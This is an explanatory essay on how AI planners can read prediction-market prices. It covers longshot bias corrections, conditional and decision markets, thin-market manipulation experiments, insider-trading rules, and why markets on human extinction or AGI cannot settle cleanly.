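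The slopes are also less certain than one would expect from millions of trades, because many trades concern the same event. After allowing for this, Le attributes roughly half of the variation in slopes to noise. The problem would probably be worse for AI contracts, since one surprise about the pace of progress could decide dozens of them together.

The correction also includes the constant a, which averaged almost zero in politics but was typically about 0.2 above or below zero in individual groups. A constant of 0.2 turns a price of 50 cents into a probability of 55 percent, while the slope alone would leave it at 50 percent.

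A planner should also avoid correcting twice for fees, caution and lost interest. Le estimated the slopes from raw prices, so they already include whatever effect these had on those trades. For an AI contract, it seems best to report two estimates, the original price and the price adjusted with a slope of about 1.7. A price of 10 cents then means a probability of roughly 2 to 10 percent, before any allowance for a wait of many years. Low trading volume and deliberate manipulation can distort the price further.

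### A ladder of deadlines

AI markets often ask whether something will happen by each of several dates. Suppose that, after any corrections, the probabilities for an event are 25 percent by the end of 2028 and 45 percent by the end of 2030. The second figure includes every case in the first, so the probability that the event happens in 2029 or 2030 is the difference:

P(2029–2030) = 45 − 25 = 20 percent.

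The remaining 55 percent covers both "after 2030" and "never", and only contracts with later deadlines could help separate the two. The three periods cover every case without overlapping, so a planner can use 25, 20 and 55 percent as scenario weights.

The 20 percent is a forecast made today. If 2028 ends without the event, the chance for the next two years becomes 20/75, or about 27 percent, provided nothing else has changed the forecast. If the planner needs a figure for each year and assumes the risk is constant, she can solve (1 − h)² = 55/75, where h is the risk in each year if the event hasn't happened yet. This gives an h of 14.4 percent. Today's forecast is then 10.8 percent for 2029 and 9.2 percent for 2030.

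Subtraction makes errors more serious. If the two probabilities are each off by 3 points in opposite directions, the difference is off by 6 points, almost a third of the 20 percent.

Uncorrected prices leave much more room for error. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the two contracts cost 25 and 45 cents and paid no interest, while traders could earn 4 percent elsewhere. Under the formula for lost interest, traders' shared belief could be anywhere from 19 to 27 percent for the 2028 deadline and from 36 to 53 percent for the 2030 deadline. The probability for the years between the deadlines could then be anywhere from about 9 to 34 percent.

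Correcting for the favourite-longshot bias also changes the difference between the two contracts' probabilities. With a slope of 1.73 for both contracts, a price of 25 cents becomes 13 percent and a price of 45 cents becomes 41 percent. The probability for the period between the contracts' dates rises from 20 to 28 percent, even though the correction lowers both contracts' probabilities.

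## Conditional markets and questions of cause

Each arrow in an event graph needs a conditional probability, and a conditional market gets one directly from traders. For the arrow from a serious AI accident to a binding treaty, an exchange could list a contract that pays $1 if governments sign a treaty, and return everyone's stakes if no accident happens first. A trader who buys at 20 cents gets her money back if there is no accident. If there is one, she gains 80 cents if a treaty follows and loses 20 if it doesn't. With A for the accident, B for the treaty and π for the price, her expected gain is

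P(A) × (P(B, given A) − π).

The buyer expects to gain whenever she thinks P(B, given A) is higher than the price, however unlikely she thinks the accident is. Trading therefore pushes the price towards P(B, given A). A second contract, which counts only if there is *no* accident, gives the probability of B without an accident.

In *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, Metaculus announced a feature that lets forecasters answer the same kind of question without staking anything. They enter one probability for the second event if the first happens and another if it doesn't. Metaculus then scores only the forecast whose condition was met.

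### Dividing one price by another

An exchange can avoid refunds by listing one contract on "A and B" and another on A alone. The planner divides the first price by the second to get P(B given A). In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson does this by splitting a dollar into four contracts, exactly one of which pays: war after a troop movement, war without one, no war after a troop movement, and no war without one.

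Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of A gives an unreliable estimate of the probability of B given A when A is unlikely. If A costs 50 cents and "A and B" costs 15, the estimate is 30 percent, and a one-cent error in the second price moves it only to 28 or 32 percent. If A costs 5 cents and "A and B" costs 1.5, the estimate is again 30 percent, but raising the second price by a cent changes it to 50 percent. If the price of A is also a cent too low, the estimate is 62.5 percent.

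When a conditional market covers only one branch, the probability for the other can also be calculated from related market prices. In 2022 Manifold had a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, but no market on the chance of a launch if NATO didn't. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight calculated the missing probability from the market prices for a launch and for a no-fly zone. The overall chance of a launch is the average of the chances with and without a no-fly zone, weighted by how likely each branch is. The market price was 18 percent with a no-fly zone, and the calculated probability was 5.4 percent without one.

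*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on Manifold, recommends replacing refunded bets with a single market that covers every combination of decision and outcome. SciCast did this on a larger scale. But a planner who wants the probability of an outcome given a rare event still has to divide one small probability by another.

### Nineteen refunds in twenty

If a condition has a 5 percent chance of being met, the exchange will refund the bets nineteen times in twenty. Suppose a trader thinks P(B, given A) is 80 percent and sees a price of 50 cents. Her expected gain is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 cents. If the exchange holds her 50 cents for a year and she could have earned 4 percent elsewhere, she gives up 2 cents of interest. At that price, only people who put the probability above 90 percent or below 10 percent have a reason to trade. *Manifold becomes a battleground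 for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, makes the same complaint about refunds and interest.

Conditional markets refund trades if the condition isn't met, so forecasters have little reason to put effort into researching a question whose condition is unlikely. This matters for AI because planners often want to know what would follow from an improbable event, such as a treaty or a disaster.

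Free forecasts avoid the lost interest but don't necessarily attract a crowd. In its Conditional Cup, Metaculus asked how likely the United States and China were to sign an AI treaty if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and how likely if it did neither. The eleven forecasters who took part gave a treaty a 1 percent chance with a ban or sale and 5 percent without. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so the site scored the 1 percent forecast and annulled the 5 percent one. The lack of a treaty is almost no evidence of whether 1 percent was right, and nobody can ever check the 5 percent forecast.

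The gap between 1 and 5 percent is also hard to interpret. Forecasters may have thought a ban would sour relations with China, or that it would show relations were already too bad for a treaty. With only eleven forecasters, the gap may also have been noise.

### A treaty that looks harmful

A scenario's weight under the chain rule is the same whichever of those explanations is right. But a planner deciding whether to campaign for a treaty needs to know how much the treaty would change the probability of an outcome, and that number can be very different from the one implied by the conditional probability.

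The table shows 1,000 invented futures. As in the earlier example, a treaty has a 30 percent chance after a serious accident and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The last two columns show the number of futures in which a catastrophe later occurs.

| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, treaty | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Accident, no treaty | 140 | 56 | 40% |
| No accident, treaty | 40 | 2 | 5% |
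| No accident, no treaty | 760 | 76 | 10% |

The treaty lowers the risk whether or not there has been an accident. Yet a catastrophe occurs in 20 of the 100 futures with a treaty and in 132 of the 900 without one. Perfectly accurate conditional markets would therefore price a catastrophe at 20 cents with a treaty and about 15 cents without. The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it after an accident, when the world is already more dangerous.

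To find the treaty's effect, the planner has to imagine all 1,000 futures with a treaty and then all 1,000 without one. With the treaty, 200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05 = 100 futures end in catastrophe, or 10 percent. Without it, 200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.10 = 160 do, or 16 percent. Statisticians write these probabilities as P(C | do(T)) and P(C | do(not T)), where C is the catastrophe, T is the treaty and "do" means that someone imposes the condition regardless of what would normally lead to it.

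Dynomight describes two ways a conditional price can mislead like this. The outcome may cause the condition, as when rising carbon emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty. Or a hidden factor may cause both. For example, a no-fly zone might not itself make nuclear war more likely, but it might reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive. A market's creators can rule out the first problem by asking about a decision next month and an outcome two years later. This doesn't rule out hidden causes, such as the accident in the earlier treaty example, which comes before both the condition and the outcome.

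Running separate markets for worlds with and without an accident would recover the correct risks in the table. But the conditions for the two treaty markets would then have only a 6 and a 4 percent chance of being met, so even more bets would be refunded. Dynomight also objects that this approach works only if the market's designer includes every common cause and leaves out anything the decision affects, which is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

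### Hanson's decision markets and the critics

In 1999 Hanson proposed using conditional prices to make decisions. A company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive would run two markets on its future share price, one that counts only if the executive goes and one only if the executive stays, and choose the option with the higher price. Futarchy applies this idea to government. Voters decide what they want, and market prices determine which policies to use to achieve it. Hanson told Open Philanthropy (2014) that, with enough money, he would start with share-price markets on the chief executives of public Fortune 500 companies. He guessed that setting them up would cost about $1 million.

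Critics say that following these markets means choosing whatever is associated with success, even if it doesn't cause success. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, argued that market prices could therefore lead a society governed by futarchy to the wrong decision. Dynomight made the argument again in 2022 and more forcefully in 2025.

Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* shows that conditional markets can favour the worse option even when the decision is based on their prices. In its example, coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who knows only this,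 but a trader will pay more for B because other people may discover which kind it is before the market closes. If they find that it always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the trader wins. If they find that it always lands tails, its price falls and the trader gets her money back.

Dynomight also proves that no other payout rule can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets below some price, because nobody sees what a rejected option would have done. Two traders who disagree only about those unseen cases expect the same payout under any rule, so they bid the same amount.

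In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in such cases, but attributes this to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before anyone decides. He recommends letting people with the decision-maker's information trade in the market, and announcing the decision time so that the decision comes right after trading. If the right time is unclear, each round of trading can include the option to wait. His post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the prices favour keeping a chief executive who should go. He designed it as a worst case, and concludes from other cases he tried that the problem is rare.

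These remedies suit a company board that runs its own market, but they are much less useful to people planning for AI, who usually want to know about decisions by governments and rival laboratories. Planners can't choose when those governments and laboratories decide, and the people who know the reasons for the decisions may not be allowed to trade.

Both sides agree that randomising some decisions would work. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does as she likes, which can include following the prices. On 20, the bets count and she flips a coin to decide. Hanson thinks adopting policies at random would be expensive, so he suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would also have to count only in the random cases.

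The treaty example suggests that they would. If governments decided by coin flip 5 percent of the time, but bets counted however the decision was made, the risk of catastrophe would be 17.9 percent with a treaty and 14.7 percent without, so the treaty would still look harmful. If bets counted only when a coin flip made the decision, the prices would be the correct 10 and 16 cents. But the exchange would then refund 39 of every 40 bets in each market, so randomising brings back the problem of unlikely conditions. Governments are also unlikely to let a coin flip decide whether they sign a treaty.

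Hanson has also suggested markets on elections that count only if the vote is very close, so that the result is nearly random. A market on a treaty could similarly count only if a legislature approved or rejected the treaty by a vote or two. But a narrow result can have effects of its own, as Dynomight points out about elections.

### Trials with people

Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin example as a real market and arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B up to about 90 percent, as Dynomight had predicted, even though A was the better coin given what they knew. Hanson's reply also held up, because the prices were right when the market closed, after the reveal. Manifold's newsletter called the set-up artificial, since real decision-makers almost never know the exact odds or when the truth will come out. That is a fair objection to treating the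 trial as typical, but hidden causes can skew conditional prices even without known odds or a scheduled reveal.

In another Manifold trial, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to each move before trading began. Traders bet on which move would help Manifold win a best-of-seven match, and Manifold played the one with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. Choosing moves at random would also win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about the method.

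Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) ran a much better trial in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists the equivalent of $50 each to bet on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17. They also scaled up payoffs for experiments with a smaller chance of selection, to give traders a reason to bet honestly on all of them.

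The traders made 4,412 trades. Ten of the top 12 results held up when repeated (83 percent), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33 percent). By the researchers' strict standard, this difference was "suggestive evidence" that prices predicted outcomes (p = 0.036). The trial shows that a decision market can attract serious trading and give useful prices even when trades on most of the middle group will be refunded. But repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the trial couldn't test whether traders can predict the *effects* of a decision.

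### Asking an AI forecaster instead

AI forecasters can answer conditional questions without the refunds that conditional markets need, and can answer as many as someone will pay for. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that three companies building such systems, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts. But good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander says the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was, though he gives no figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average smart person.

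AI forecasters could also try to separate cause from association by making forecasts for every combination of background facts, then comparing worlds that match on all those facts and differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. The comparison could still mislead if the list omits a fact that influences both the decision and the outcome. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

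Testing a causal forecast normally requires seeing what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers make this possible with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which computer-controlled nations compete over hundreds of turns. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of roughly 300 lines, plus maps. The forecaster then predicts outcomes such as how many cities a nation will have 30 to 210 turns later. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the game continue, and score the forecast against the result.

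They tried two changes: switching a nation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. Knowing about the change improved the average score of each of the nine AI models in the main comparison, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These are probably differences in Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. The test is easy, because a model passes if its forecast moves any closer to the outcome.

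A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models, is more worrying. It scored 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 when it was told about the switch to a republic, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the content of a condition and not just to the word "if". The result also suggests that the model responded badly, which is hard to reconcile with the gains for the nine.

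The design is more informative than these early results. The researchers plan to replay the same position many times, to separate the effect of a change from luck, and to record how often events occur together across many unaltered games. Forecasts of P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) could then have separate correct answers, which would show whether an AI can tell the two apart. The current release doesn't include those games, and the ten people in a human trial answered no questions about changes, so there is also no human baseline.

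Alexander argues that Freeciv can still give preliminary evidence, because the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world. Lee and colleagues are more cautious, because the game's nations follow fixed rules and don't adapt as real opponents do. Much of an AI treaty's effect would depend on how laboratories and governments adapted to it.

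## Thin markets and price manipulation

The corrections described so far assume that a price reflects the beliefs of many traders, which often isn't true for AI contracts. In a thin market, where little money is available to trade against, one person can move the price by several percentage points with a dollar or two, and the price may still be distorted months later.

### What it costs to move a price

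Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the sponsor of an automated market maker chooses a number b that sets the liquidity. Raising the price of "Yes" from p to q costs

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If b is $100, moving the price from 10 to 20 percent costs 100 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about $11.80, and the buyer gets 81 shares. If 10 percent was the right probability, those shares are worth $8.10 on average, so she expects to lose only $3.70. Someone who wants people to read that the risk of an AI disaster has doubled might accept that loss.

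A trader who knows that 10 percent is right can expect to make the same $3.70 by pushing the price back. But he has to buy 81 "No" shares at between 80 and 90 cents each, which ties up $69.30. That is a good deal if the contract resolves next week. If it resolves in three years and he could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, even the cheapest "No" share would only match that return, so he has no reason to correct the price. It therefore takes little money to inflate the small probability of a distant event, but correcting it ties up much more money for years.

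A sponsor can make the market harder to move by raising b. With b at $10,000, the same push costs $1,178 and the reward for undoing it is $367. If the market opened at 50 percent, the sponsor could lose up to b × ln 2, or $6,931. But the trader who corrects the price also has to tie up $6,931, so his percentage return is no better and the three-year wait still deters him.

Manifold uses a different formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains it for a market that opens at 50 percent. The market maker holds y "Yes" shares and n "No" shares, and the price of "Yes" is n/(n + y). When a trader spends x mana on "Yes", the market maker creates x shares of each kind and adds them to its reserves. It then gives the trader enough "Yes" shares to bring y × n back to its earlier value.

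If the market opened with 100 "Yes" and 100 "No" shares and the price then fell to 10 percent, its reserves are now 300 "Yes" and 33.3 "No" shares. At 20 percent they would be 200 and 50, so a trader must pay 16.7 mana to move the price there. If 10 percent was right, the trader's expected loss is 5 mana. Under Hanson's rule with b = 100, this move would cost less, though a small move near 50 percent would cost the same.

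Polymarket uses an order book instead of a formula. Traders post offers, and the price moves when someone takes all the offers at the current price. Suppose sellers offer 200 "Yes" shares at 12 cents, 300 at 15 and 500 at 19, and the next offer is at 25. Buying those 1,000 shares costs $164 and raises the lowest offer from 12 cents to 25. If half of those sellers cancel their offers overnight, the same increase costs much less.

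A trader can also change Polymarket's displayed probability without trading. If the highest bid is 10 cents and the lowest offer is 18 cents, the site displays the midpoint, 14 percent. A new bid of 16 cents raises the displayed probability to 17 percent and costs the bidder nothing unless somebody sells to her.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long manipulation affects a market's price. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they selected 817 Manifold markets with at least ten traders each, on subjects that included elections, wars and the pace of AI. For each market, they chose at random whether to buy enough "Yes" shares to raise the price by 5 points, buy enough "No" shares to lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. They skipped any market where moving the price that far would have cost more than 200 mana, which was then worth $2.

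Immediately after the bets, prices relative to their starting levels were 10 points higher in the "Yes" group than in the "No" group. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, or 5.9 among the 771 markets still unresolved at that point. On average, then, two months after a single bet of $2 or less, the price was still about 3 points from where it would have been without the bet.

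Some markets recovered faster than others. The table gives the gap that remained after one week, in percentage points.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it, or with more of it | Other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
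| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Recent trading made the largest difference to how much prices recovered. In markets where anyone had traded in the previous day, about half of the push disappeared within a week, compared with about a fifth in the rest. Total volume since a market opened was the weakest predictor of recovery, and the difference between high-volume and low-volume markets could easily be due to chance. Markets with more traders recovered more, but even in the quarter with the most traders, an average of 56, only 37 percent of the push had disappeared after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for some other reason, such as clearer questions.

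They offer two explanations for why prices don't recover completely. The first is that traders have limited money and don't want to risk too much of it on one question. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, trading reversed only about 40 percent of a push from 50 to 55 percent before the price settled. The second is that traders who see a price rise by 5 points may suppose that the buyer knew something and raise their own estimates. That would explain why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, since traders could consult the forecast there.

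Starting in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with real money, in 110 Manifold markets whose currency could be converted into dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank over the next six days, perhaps faster than before, but prices in the "Yes" group stayed higher on every day they recorded. Manifold then closed these markets, which ended the experiment early.

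These results are probably too optimistic for AI planners. The main experiment excluded markets resolving after 2025, partly because the researchers thought distant questions might be easier to manipulate, but planners most want to use markets on distant questions. Rasooly and Rozzi also bet only once per market, whereas a motivated manipulator could keep buying. A much larger price change might fade faster, though, because other traders would find the new price hard to believe.

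### Why earlier manipulators failed

Most earlier research found that manipulation fades quickly. In a 2004 review that Rasooly and Rozzi quote, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation attempts had little visible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase". The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices there also recovered.

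Hanson and two other economists, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, tested price manipulation in a laboratory market. They paid some participants extra if the price ended up high. The other participants knew that manipulators were present, so they adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the final prices were as accurate as without manipulators. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can improve a market. Because she is willing to lose money, better-informed people have more to gain by trading against her and more reason to research the question.

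Manipulated prices were easy to correct in these settings. Racegoers and election traders find out within hours or months whether they were right, so they don't have to lock up their money for years. They also tend to agree roughly on what the price should be, because they can consult past races or opinion polls. The laboratory participants knew what the manipulators wanted. On a question like whether AI will have caused a disaster by 2035, traders have no polls, agree little on the price and face a long wait for the outcome. Few people would notice if someone manipulated the price.

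The older field studies were also too small to detect what Rasooly and Rozzi found. With 15 bets in two markets, a researcher can't distinguish a lasting effect of 2 or 3 points from ordinary price changes. In historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation either. Hanson's argument depends on informed traders turning up, and in most of the 817 markets nobody had traded in the previous 24 hours.

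### Attention and accuracy on Polymarket

Busy markets should be more accurate if they correct mistakes faster. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) examined the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume between January 2024 and March 2026. They ranked each market by volume, number of transactions and number of active accounts, and averaged the three ranks into an attention score. For the 679 markets with a yes-or-no result and a usable price, they measured the gap between the price a week before resolution and the outcome, counting "Yes" as 100 and "No" as 0.

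The price was within 25 points of the outcome in 515 of the 679 markets. Among the quarter of markets that got the most attention, 19 of 171 (11 percent) missed by more than 25 points, compared with 145 of the other 508 (29 percent). Those 19 markets still accounted for 22 percent of all the money traded in the sample, mostly because they included the 2024 US presidential election, where Donald Trump stood at 67 percent a week before he won.

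Mancino and colleagues call the 515 markets "well-calibrated", but their measure doesn't test calibration, as that example shows. It counts any price between 25 and 75 percent as a failure whatever the outcome, even if the price was exactly right. The difference between 11 and 29 percent may therefore partly reflect which questions were easy to answer a week ahead.

The sample also differs greatly from most AI questions. Polymarket hosted about 623,000 markets in that period, so the top 1,000 are less than 0.2 percent of them, and even the "low attention" markets in the sample were among the site's largest. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92 percent of the site's volume. Mancino and colleagues say their result applies to deep markets, not to the whole platform. The result offers some reassurance about a heavily traded contract that resolves next week, but almost none about a ten-year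 contract with 50 traders.

### An AI market that moves too easily

Manifold's "Which AI future will we get?" is a market of the second kind, based on the five worlds that Aaronson and Barak described. This market and a nearly identical one on Manifold are about 2150, while Metaculus has the same question for 2050. The table gives the probabilities, in percent, at several points in time for each market. Within each market, more participants means a later point, because the number of participants can only rise.

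| Source and number of participants | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 44 | 5 | 18 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Manifold, 51 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 33 | 16 |
| Manifold, 55 | 0.7 | 38 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
| Manifold, 69 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Manifold, second market, 73 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Manifold, second market, 77 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |
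| Metaculus, 220 | 12 | 27 | 23 | 20 | 18 |
| Metaculus, 230 | 12 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 17 |

In the first market, the probability of extinction fell from 22 to 9 percent and then rose to 30. It would be hard to find news that explains both these changes and AI-Fizzle's fall from 20 to 0.7 percent. The AI-Fizzle fall took four new traders and 351 mana of trading, or about $3.50 at the rate Rasooly and Rozzi give. These changes don't prove manipulation, since a few people with sincere but different opinions would produce the same pattern. In either case, a planner who looked on the wrong day would be misled.

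The two Manifold markets should have nearly the same prices, and one trader pointed out the duplicate, "if anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years". If extinction was at 30 percent in the first market and 7 percent in the second, a trader could have bet against it in the first and for it in the second for a total of 77 cents, and collected $1 as long as both markets resolved the same way. But she would have had to wait until 2150, for a return of about 0.2 percent a year.

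Unusually, the first market's creator says he will use the market's own probabilities as a guide when he resolves it, unless he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. He describes it as "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and may divide the payout among several answers in unclear cases.

If a market's price helps determine its payout, a trader can profit by pushing the price. In the earlier example with b at $100, a buyer spent $11.80 on 81 shares to raise the price from 10 to 20 percent. If the market then paid out at that price, 20 cents per share, she would receive $16.20 and make $4.40, instead of expecting to lose $3.70. The creator's right to overrule a manipulated price limits this danger. But a payout based on the market price still gives traders a reason to guess what other traders will think in 2150, which may have little to do with what AI will have done by then.

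Traders can have the same motive without such a rule, because a trader who plans to sell next month only needs to predict next month's price. When someone asked in the second market what the point of betting was, another user answered that one might believe "the perceived probability will increase in the future".

### People who already know the answer

Staff at AI companies often know when a model will come out, and a few of them set the date. According to Gizmodo, citing Wired, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. A lucky or well-read outsider could make the same trades, so the flags don't prove insider trading.

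*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using unpublished search data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. He allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most searched-for person of 2025, then placed new bets when internal figures put the singer D4vd ahead. In a smaller case, Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he bet with "near-perfect" success on videos by his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast (Fortune, 2026).

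Hanson thinks insiders should be allowed to trade. He told Fortune that "you want them trading" because the market exists to inform decisions (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Suppose outsiders give a new model a 50 percent chance of release by the end of June, and an employee knows that the company has postponed it to September. If she sells until the price reaches 5 percent, everyone who reads the price is better informed.

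The people who trade with her lose money because she has that information, and they may stop trading. Suppose a dealer offers to buy and sell a contract on an event with a 50 percent chance. One customer in ten knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55 of every 100 orders will be to buy, 10 from insiders and 45 from everyone else. If it isn't, only 45 will be. The chance given a buy order is therefore 55 percent, so the dealer must charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay at most 45 cents. If four customers in ten are insiders, these prices become 70 and 30 cents. Few people without inside information will want to trade at those prices, and on days when no insider is active, the market will provide very little information.

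An insider who controls the outcome creates a worse problem, because she can bring about the result she bet on. If a manager delays a release by a week to win a bet, the bet has changed the event the market was supposed to predict.

Kalshi and Polymarket have sided against Hanson. On 23 March 2026, both announced new measures to curb insider trading, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Polymarket now bars people from trading on confidential information if that would breach a duty to someone else, or on tips from a person who had such a duty. It also bars them from betting on events they have enough authority to influence. Under these rules, an OpenAI employee couldn't legitimately bet on a release date, but someone who found the date on a carelessly published web page probably could.

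In June 2026 Kalshi began giving proposed markets a risk score. The score rises if the question concerns something like a product release, or if one person or an "opaque group" decides the outcome. The release of an AI model fits both descriptions. For risky markets, Kalshi collects traders' employment details and screens out likely insiders. It may refuse to list risky markets that it considers unimportant, so some AI questions may never get a price there.

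It is harder to judge how well the exchanges enforce their rules. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports Kalshi's claim that it opened more investigations in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it opened over 200. But Kalshi's June announcement gives "150+" for that quarter, along with more than 100 blocked trades and five disciplinary actions.

Insider trading matters to planners mainly on short-term questions, because an employee may know what her company will release next month but has no inside knowledge of what AI will do to the economy by 2040. If the new rules work, the price of a release-date contract won't reflect what the company's staff know, so a steady price won't be evidence that nothing is happening inside the company.

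### What to check before using a price

A planner can look for most of these problems in a few minutes:

- How many people have traded, and did a few of them do most of it? Polymarket lets anyone see who holds each contract. A few dozen traders are not enough, since 69 people didn't keep the extinction price steady on Manifold.
- How much would it cost to move the price by 5 points? Manifold shows users how far a trade will move the price before they make it. On an order book, the planner can add up the offers within 5 cents of the current price. If the answer is $20, anyone who cares about the question can afford to change it.
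- When was the last trade? A price that nobody has touched for a month can't reflect this month's news, and Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that quiet markets are the slowest to recover from a push.
- Does an outside estimate agree? It should cover the same event and deadline, and come from people who didn't simply copy the market. Metaculus gave extinction about 17 percent by 2050, while Manifold's second market gave it 7 percent by 2150. A later deadline can't make extinction less likely, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

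Averaging a price over the past month smooths out brief jumps but does little to correct a lasting distortion. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, more than two-thirds of the gap remained after 30 days. If a price fails these checks, the planner can give more weight to the outside estimate and show the market's recent range beside it. For the first Manifold market, that range is 9 to 30 percent, so any scenario weight she multiplies by the market's price will vary more than threefold.

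## Bets that cannot be paid or cleanly settled

Planners most want probabilities for human extinction and the arrival of AGI, but prediction markets are not good at estimating either. More traders and money would not fix this, because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, and people don't agree on what counts as AGI.

### Nobody left to collect

Suppose that at the end of 2026, a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 costs 10 cents. The table shows what each side gets.

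| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Buy "Yes" for 10 cents | Loses 10 cents | Wins $1 that nobody can spend |
| Buy "No" for 90 cents | Gains 10 cents | Loses 90 cents that nobody will miss |

A trader can gain or lose money only in the first column, where "Yes" always loses. Someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely therefore has no more financial reason to buy "Yes" than someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

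Let q be a trader's probability of extinction, π the price of "Yes", and G the growth of a dollar invested elsewhere. If she values only money she can spend after the deadline, her expected gain from buying "No" instead of investing is

(1 − q) × (1 − G(1 − π)).

Her belief q changes the size of this gain but not whether it is positive. At 4 percent interest over four years, G is 1.17, and "No" is worth buying whenever "Yes" costs more than about 14.5 cents. Below that, nobody has a reason to trade on either side, so a price of 7 cents is consistent with any belief. People may still buy "Yes" to resell it before the deadline, to draw attention to the risk, or for fun, but a planner can't infer a probability from those motives.

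Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets with this problem. In one, on how AI would kill everyone if it did, traders favoured a slow takeover of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. A commenter warned that such markets are "mana-weighted polls" because traders can't benefit from "Yes" shares. The list also includes markets that can pay while people are alive, but these are only about whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year.

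Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* cancels all bets if everyone is dead. Its 28 traders gave 33 percent to an AI winter, 27 percent to benign superintelligence, 17 percent to a moratorium and 23 percent to other reasons. Winners can collect, but the prices contain no information about the chance of survival because bets are refunded if humanity dies out. The "benign" label is also misleading, since the market's creator decided that it covers a superintelligence that kills many people, as long as the species survives.

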